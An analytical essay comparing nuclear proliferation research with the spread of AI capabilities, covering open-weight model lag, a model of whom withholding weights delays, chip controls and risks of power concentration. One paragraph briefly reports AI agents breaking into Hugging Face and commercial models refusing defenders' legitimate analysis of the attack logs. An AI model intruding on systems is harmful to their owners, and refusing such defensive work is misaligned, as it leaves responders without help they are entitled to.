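Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, challenged the view, then held by most American officials and scholars, that states seek the bomb when they face a serious military threat and have no other way to meet it. He set this "security model" beside two others. In the domestic politics model, a bomb serves the interests of particular politicians, scientists or officials. In the norms model, building a bomb, or refusing to, symbolizes a country's modernity and identity.

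In the security model, proliferation resembles a chain reaction. On this view, the Soviet Union needed a bomb because America had one, India exploded a device in 1974 because China had tested one in 1964, and Pakistan then had to follow India. A weaker state can rely on a nuclear ally instead, but it can't be sure that the ally would risk retaliation on its behalf.

More than one model can explain the same decision. South Africa built six atomic bombs in the 1980s and destroyed them in 1991. President de Klerk said the programme was a response to the Soviet threat and the Cuban troops in Angola, and that threat had almost vanished by 1989. But his government may also have expected to lose power, and it had reason not to leave the bombs to its successors.

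Sagan thinks each model fits some cases well and others badly, which complicates policy. If the United States promises to defend an ally with nuclear weapons, the ally has less reason to build its own, but the promise also implies that such weapons are useful and so weakens the norm against them. Farago (2025) replies in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that the domestic politics and norms models can't replace the security model, because security concerns also shape both.

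Scholars call a state "latent" if it has no nuclear weapon but could build one fairly quickly. In 1996, 57 states were running or building nuclear reactors, and about thirty had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty increases the number of latent states because it promotes nuclear power in exchange for inspections of nuclear material. Members can leave the treaty with three months' notice. Sagan therefore thought the lasting problem was to keep latent states from wanting a weapon, and that officials paid too much attention to supply.

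Wanting a capable AI model reveals very little, because almost everyone wants one for ordinary reasons. Analysts need to explain why some actors want to use it for mass harm. They also have to assess latency, or how far an actor is from having the capability, differently. For a state that wants to train its own frontier model, they can estimate how far it is from having the necessary chips, electricity and engineers. A group that downloads a model may have it within a day, so a useful estimate of its latency has to cover everything else the attack requires.

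### Counting nuclear programmes

In 2004, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published a statistical study of 154 countries between 1945 and 2000. They estimated each country's chance, in each year, of moving to a later stage in a sequence of four: no interest in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them, and having them. Countries were more likely to advance if they faced outside threats, had no great power to protect them, had reached a certain level of economic development, and traded little with the rest of the world.

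Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) distinguished between starting a nuclear weapons programme and possessing a weapon. They found that security concerns and technical ability helped explain which states started programmes. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, but the treaty may not be the reason, since states with no interest in a bomb would be the most willing to sign.

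These studies rest on few events, since only ten countries are known to have built a nuclear bomb. If a dataset contains ten acquisitions in 6,000 country-years in which a state could have acquired one, the rate is 1 in 600 per country-year. Chance alone could easily move that rate up or down by a third, because a count of ten typically varies by about √10, or roughly 3. Ten events are also far too few to separate the effects of a dozen causes. Mark Bell later tested the factors that scholars had proposed and found that few of them robustly explained proliferation.

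The dates when states acquired nuclear weapons can also be uncertain. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and for the next two decades it could assemble weapons at short notice but deployed none, so a researcher has to decide when to count it as a nuclear-armed state. South Africa kept its bombs secret until after it had destroyed them.

Even so, the evidence on nuclear proliferation is much better than the evidence on AI misuse. Nuclear scholars have ten acquisitions to study, whereas researchers studying catastrophic AI misuse have no events. Nuclear scholars also know which states could have built a bomb and did not, and nobody can calculate a rate without such cases. The technology they study is fairly stable too. A bomb from 1945 would still count as a bomb, but an analyst could learn little from a 2023 frontier model about what an attacker can do now.

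### Five differences and two cases

The table compares nuclear weapons with two AI cases from earlier sections.

| | Nuclear weapons | A captured government that holds a model lawfully | A group that downloads an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Material, devices and skill | Nothing | A file that anyone can copy |
| What to count | States that have a bomb | Harmful uses | Harmful uses, or attempts |
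| Who acts | Usually a state | A faction inside a state | A few dozen people, perhaps with a patron |
| What inspectors can check | Material, plants and test explosions | Data centres and records, if the government lets them in | Large clusters of chips, but not copies of the file |
| Peaceful uses | Power and medicine, which don't need a bomb | Ordinary administration, with the same model | Almost anything, with the same model |

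A faction that takes over a government already using a frontier model can gain access to it without importing chips or stealing the weights. The number of holders stays the same, so an analyst who only counts holders would miss the change.

Inspectors would not help much either. A nuclear inspector looks for material that a state has promised not to divert. A government is allowed to have the model, so an inspector would need to see what officials do with it. Suppose the tax ministry uses a model to choose whom to audit. It would use the same model, computers and staff whether it picked the president's opponents or picked people at random, and only the list of names would differ. A court that was still independent could examine that list, but a foreign inspector would probably never see it.

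When groups can download a model, much of the analysis used for weapons proliferation applies again, including who can get the capability, how soon, and what they could do before. But a state that gives another state enriched uranium has less left, and the recipient gets a limited amount, whereas a developer that publishes weights keeps its own copy and makes the model available to every group in the world at once. This simultaneous release also undermines statistical analysis of acquisitions, because a hundred groups that acquire a model on the same day are closer to one event than to a hundred independent ones.

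Counting the holders of a model would be nearly useless, since almost everyone who downloads one is harmless. The spread also cannot be reversed. After South Africa gave up its bombs, international inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records, but nobody can prove that a group has deleted its last copy of a model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Many people measure the spread of AI by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate of the lag was three months.

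The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's and AISI's figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag grew between July and October.

The usual way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to take its score on its release date and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method to calculate that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model had already reached 60. A short lag in months can therefore hide a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly.

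Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on tests whose questions are private. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

A lag of four or eight months on a general index doesn't measure how far terrorists are behind the best AI companies in their ability to do harm. The index averages over many skills, and an attack may depend on one at which open models are unusually good or bad. A group may also lack the hardware to run a large model. The developer of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, published its weights in July 2026, eleven days after announcing it, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the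 frontier within a year, so a group with little money might have to wait longer than the index suggests.

Safeguards can make the figure misleading in the opposite direction. If a closed model refuses to help the separatists at all, a weaker open model that never refuses may be the first that is useful to them, even though it hasn't caught up with the closed one.

The harm also depends on how quickly defenders act, even when the lag between closed and open models is the same. Suppose a closed model learns to find a certain weakness in January, an open model can do it in July, and the separatists need three more months to prepare. If the grid operator fixes the weakness in August, the separatists are too late. If the fix takes until the following January, the grid is exposed for three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed how much slow fixes can matter. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes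 that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### Whom does withholding a model delay?

A developer that keeps its weights private hopes to delay attackers, but it also delays defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these delays in a mathematical model with three kinds of actor. Sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states, have other ways to get a comparable model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

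In the model, an actor without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). That chance is also the most an immediate release can add to the actor's access at time t. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and assumes opportunistic attackers find no substitute.

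| Actor | Average wait | Chance of a substitute after one year | Access that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversary | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defender | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attacker | No substitute | 0% | 100 points |

Withholding therefore delays the opportunistic attackers most and the hostile state least. It could delay the separatists a lot or only a little, depending on whether their foreign patron would share a stolen model with them.

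The table doesn't settle whether to release the model. One attacker may do more damage with it than a thousand defenders can prevent, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey adds these costs, along with the benefits of open access, and compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and everyone else gets the weights later.
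- **Safeguarded release:** the developer publishes the weights with default safeguards, which skilled users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted release:** the developer publishes the weights with almost no safeguards.

A defender-first window gives a real head start only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

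μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversary's rate. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, a one-year window works about 70 percent of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), the chance of success falls to 11 percent, and even an endless window would hardly improve it. Keeping a model private for a year helps little if hospitals and grid operators take two years to install the fixes.

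Commey ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Safeguarded release came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 percent. These figures aren't probabilities that a policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3 percent with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 7.7 percent with a narrower one. Controlled access did best where casual misuse was severe, the case that most worries people who study terrorism.

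The model treats each actor's search for a substitute as independent, but in practice a rival company may publish a comparable AI model, giving adversaries, defenders and amateurs a substitute on the same day. In that case, withholding delays all three groups equally, until the rival's release. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such common shocks and that nobody has measured its main inputs. The model also takes the loss from a catastrophe as given, so it can't be used to determine how much weight a catastrophe deserves.

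The analysis includes political capture only as part of a single penalty for controlled access, which also covers surveillance and compromise of the provider. Controlled access is best in 25.8 percent of cases when this penalty is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7 percent when it is in the highest quarter. The size of the penalty may therefore determine whether controlled access is best for a planner worried about captured governments.

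### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, makes the best-known case for treating AI like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its nonproliferation measures target "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superpowers to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

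Some advocates of chip controls want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips are where the records say. Cameras that reveal tampering could watch data centres between visits. Chips could also report their rough location and stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission to run. These advocates would start with chips, arguing that computing power largely determines how capable a model is and that officials can count chips, unlike ideas.

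They propose securing model weights well enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. They think stopping the most capable states is implausible, because the effort could take years and would drive away foreign researchers American companies depend on. They believe the public release of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They therefore argue that governments should agree never to let anyone publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

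For models that the public can use, they recommend refusal training and monitoring, as Casper does, along with identity checks, so that a real virologist could get help that a stranger couldn't. They want governments to test the safeguards, partly because much of the knowledge about such weapons is secret. They also want developers to be partly liable by default if someone uses their model to cause great harm. They prefer liability to licensing developers because the best safeguards can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

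Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that enemies have cooperated on such controls before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. They think China could have the same reason to track its chips.

### Would the capability spread anyway?

The comparison between chips and uranium is weakest in how a group gets its model. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but a developer needs a huge number of chips only once, to train a model that others can then copy without limit. Chip controls can reduce how many actors train frontier models and how many copies any one actor can run, but they do little to stop a group that needs only one copy. Commey notes that American chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained, and China's government promotes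 open-source AI abroad.

Supporters can reply that a delay is still valuable if defenders use it, and that the ban on publication would cover only a few dangerous abilities. An attack that needs thousands of copies running at once would also require many chips. These replies are good for biology, where a government can use an extra year to improve disease surveillance, but weaker for abilities that come with general progress. Zhang points out that the same abilities seem to make frontier models both valuable and dangerous, so the ban might cover many useful models.

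An agreement not to publish would at least be easy to monitor, because a release that reaches terrorists also reaches everyone else. But inspectors would notice a violation only after it was too late to undo. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because the treaty has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining it.

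Controls can also keep models from people who need them for defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. Commey warns that one incident can't show how often this happens, and suggests that trusted responders could get either an emergency mode from the developer or their own vetted model, which could remain unpublished.

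### Would the controls concentrate power?

If chips need regular permission to keep working, whoever grants it can switch off the computers of a rival company, a university or an opposition newspaper. A government could use identity checks to learn which scientists and journalists use a model, and for what. A faction that captured the government would inherit these powers, so the most effective measures against terrorists could be especially useful to a would-be dictator.

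*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial reply. It opposes any attempt by one state to monopolise advanced AI, and warns that AI surveillance might produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime". It predicts that several powers will keep their own capable models. This would protect countries from one another but leave citizens unprotected from their own government.

A better reply is to divide control over the switch, so that running chips requires permission from any two of three authorities in different countries. No single government could then turn chips off by refusing. This would also make it harder to cut off a real terrorist quickly, but the delay is acceptable if the authorities can still agree within days. Developers could also keep customer records where the police need a warrant to see them, though this helps only while judges are independent.

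Another approach relies less on restriction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Keeping a model from terrorists reduces the threat, fixing weaknesses in the grid reduces vulnerability, and heated shelters reduce the consequences. If each factor fell by a third, the risk would fall by about 70 percent (1 − (2/3)³). The federation recommends delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers, while strengthening defences and preparing for when prevention fails. It adds that resilience should not be an excuse for risks that could have been prevented earlier. In the separatist case, this combination seems better than either restriction or openness alone, because shelters work even if the weights leak and don't give officials new power over computers.

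### What each field could borrow

Researchers on AI misuse could adapt Singh and Way's ladder to armed groups, which conflict researchers already list by year. For each group and year, they could record whether the group showed no interest in AI, explored it, used it in an attack, or caused mass harm with it. The data would include groups that did nothing with AI, which collections of alarming cases leave out.

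The top of the ladder would still reveal little. If researchers followed 500 groups for three years and saw no catastrophe, the data would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 500 per group each year (by a standard rule, 3 divided by 1,500 group-years), or about one catastrophe a year across all 500 groups. The lower steps would be more useful, because they happen often enough for researchers to compare groups with and without capable models.

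Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience in checking declarations against physical evidence. That experience could help governments verify where large numbers of chips are and whether a company has built an undeclared data centre, but it would not help them find out what someone asked a model to do.

Proliferation scholars could borrow a question from AI scenario work, which is what happens when someone else takes control of a state that lawfully holds a weapon. In April 1961, French generals rebelled in Algeria while France had a nuclear device at its test site in the Sahara. The French exploded it on 25 April, before the revolt was over, and historians disagree about whether they hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels. In a dataset of nuclear states, France's entry is the same before, during and after that week. For each nuclear state and year, researchers could add who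 can order a weapon's use and whether anyone can refuse. The same two entries would be useful for any government that runs its ministries or its army with AI.
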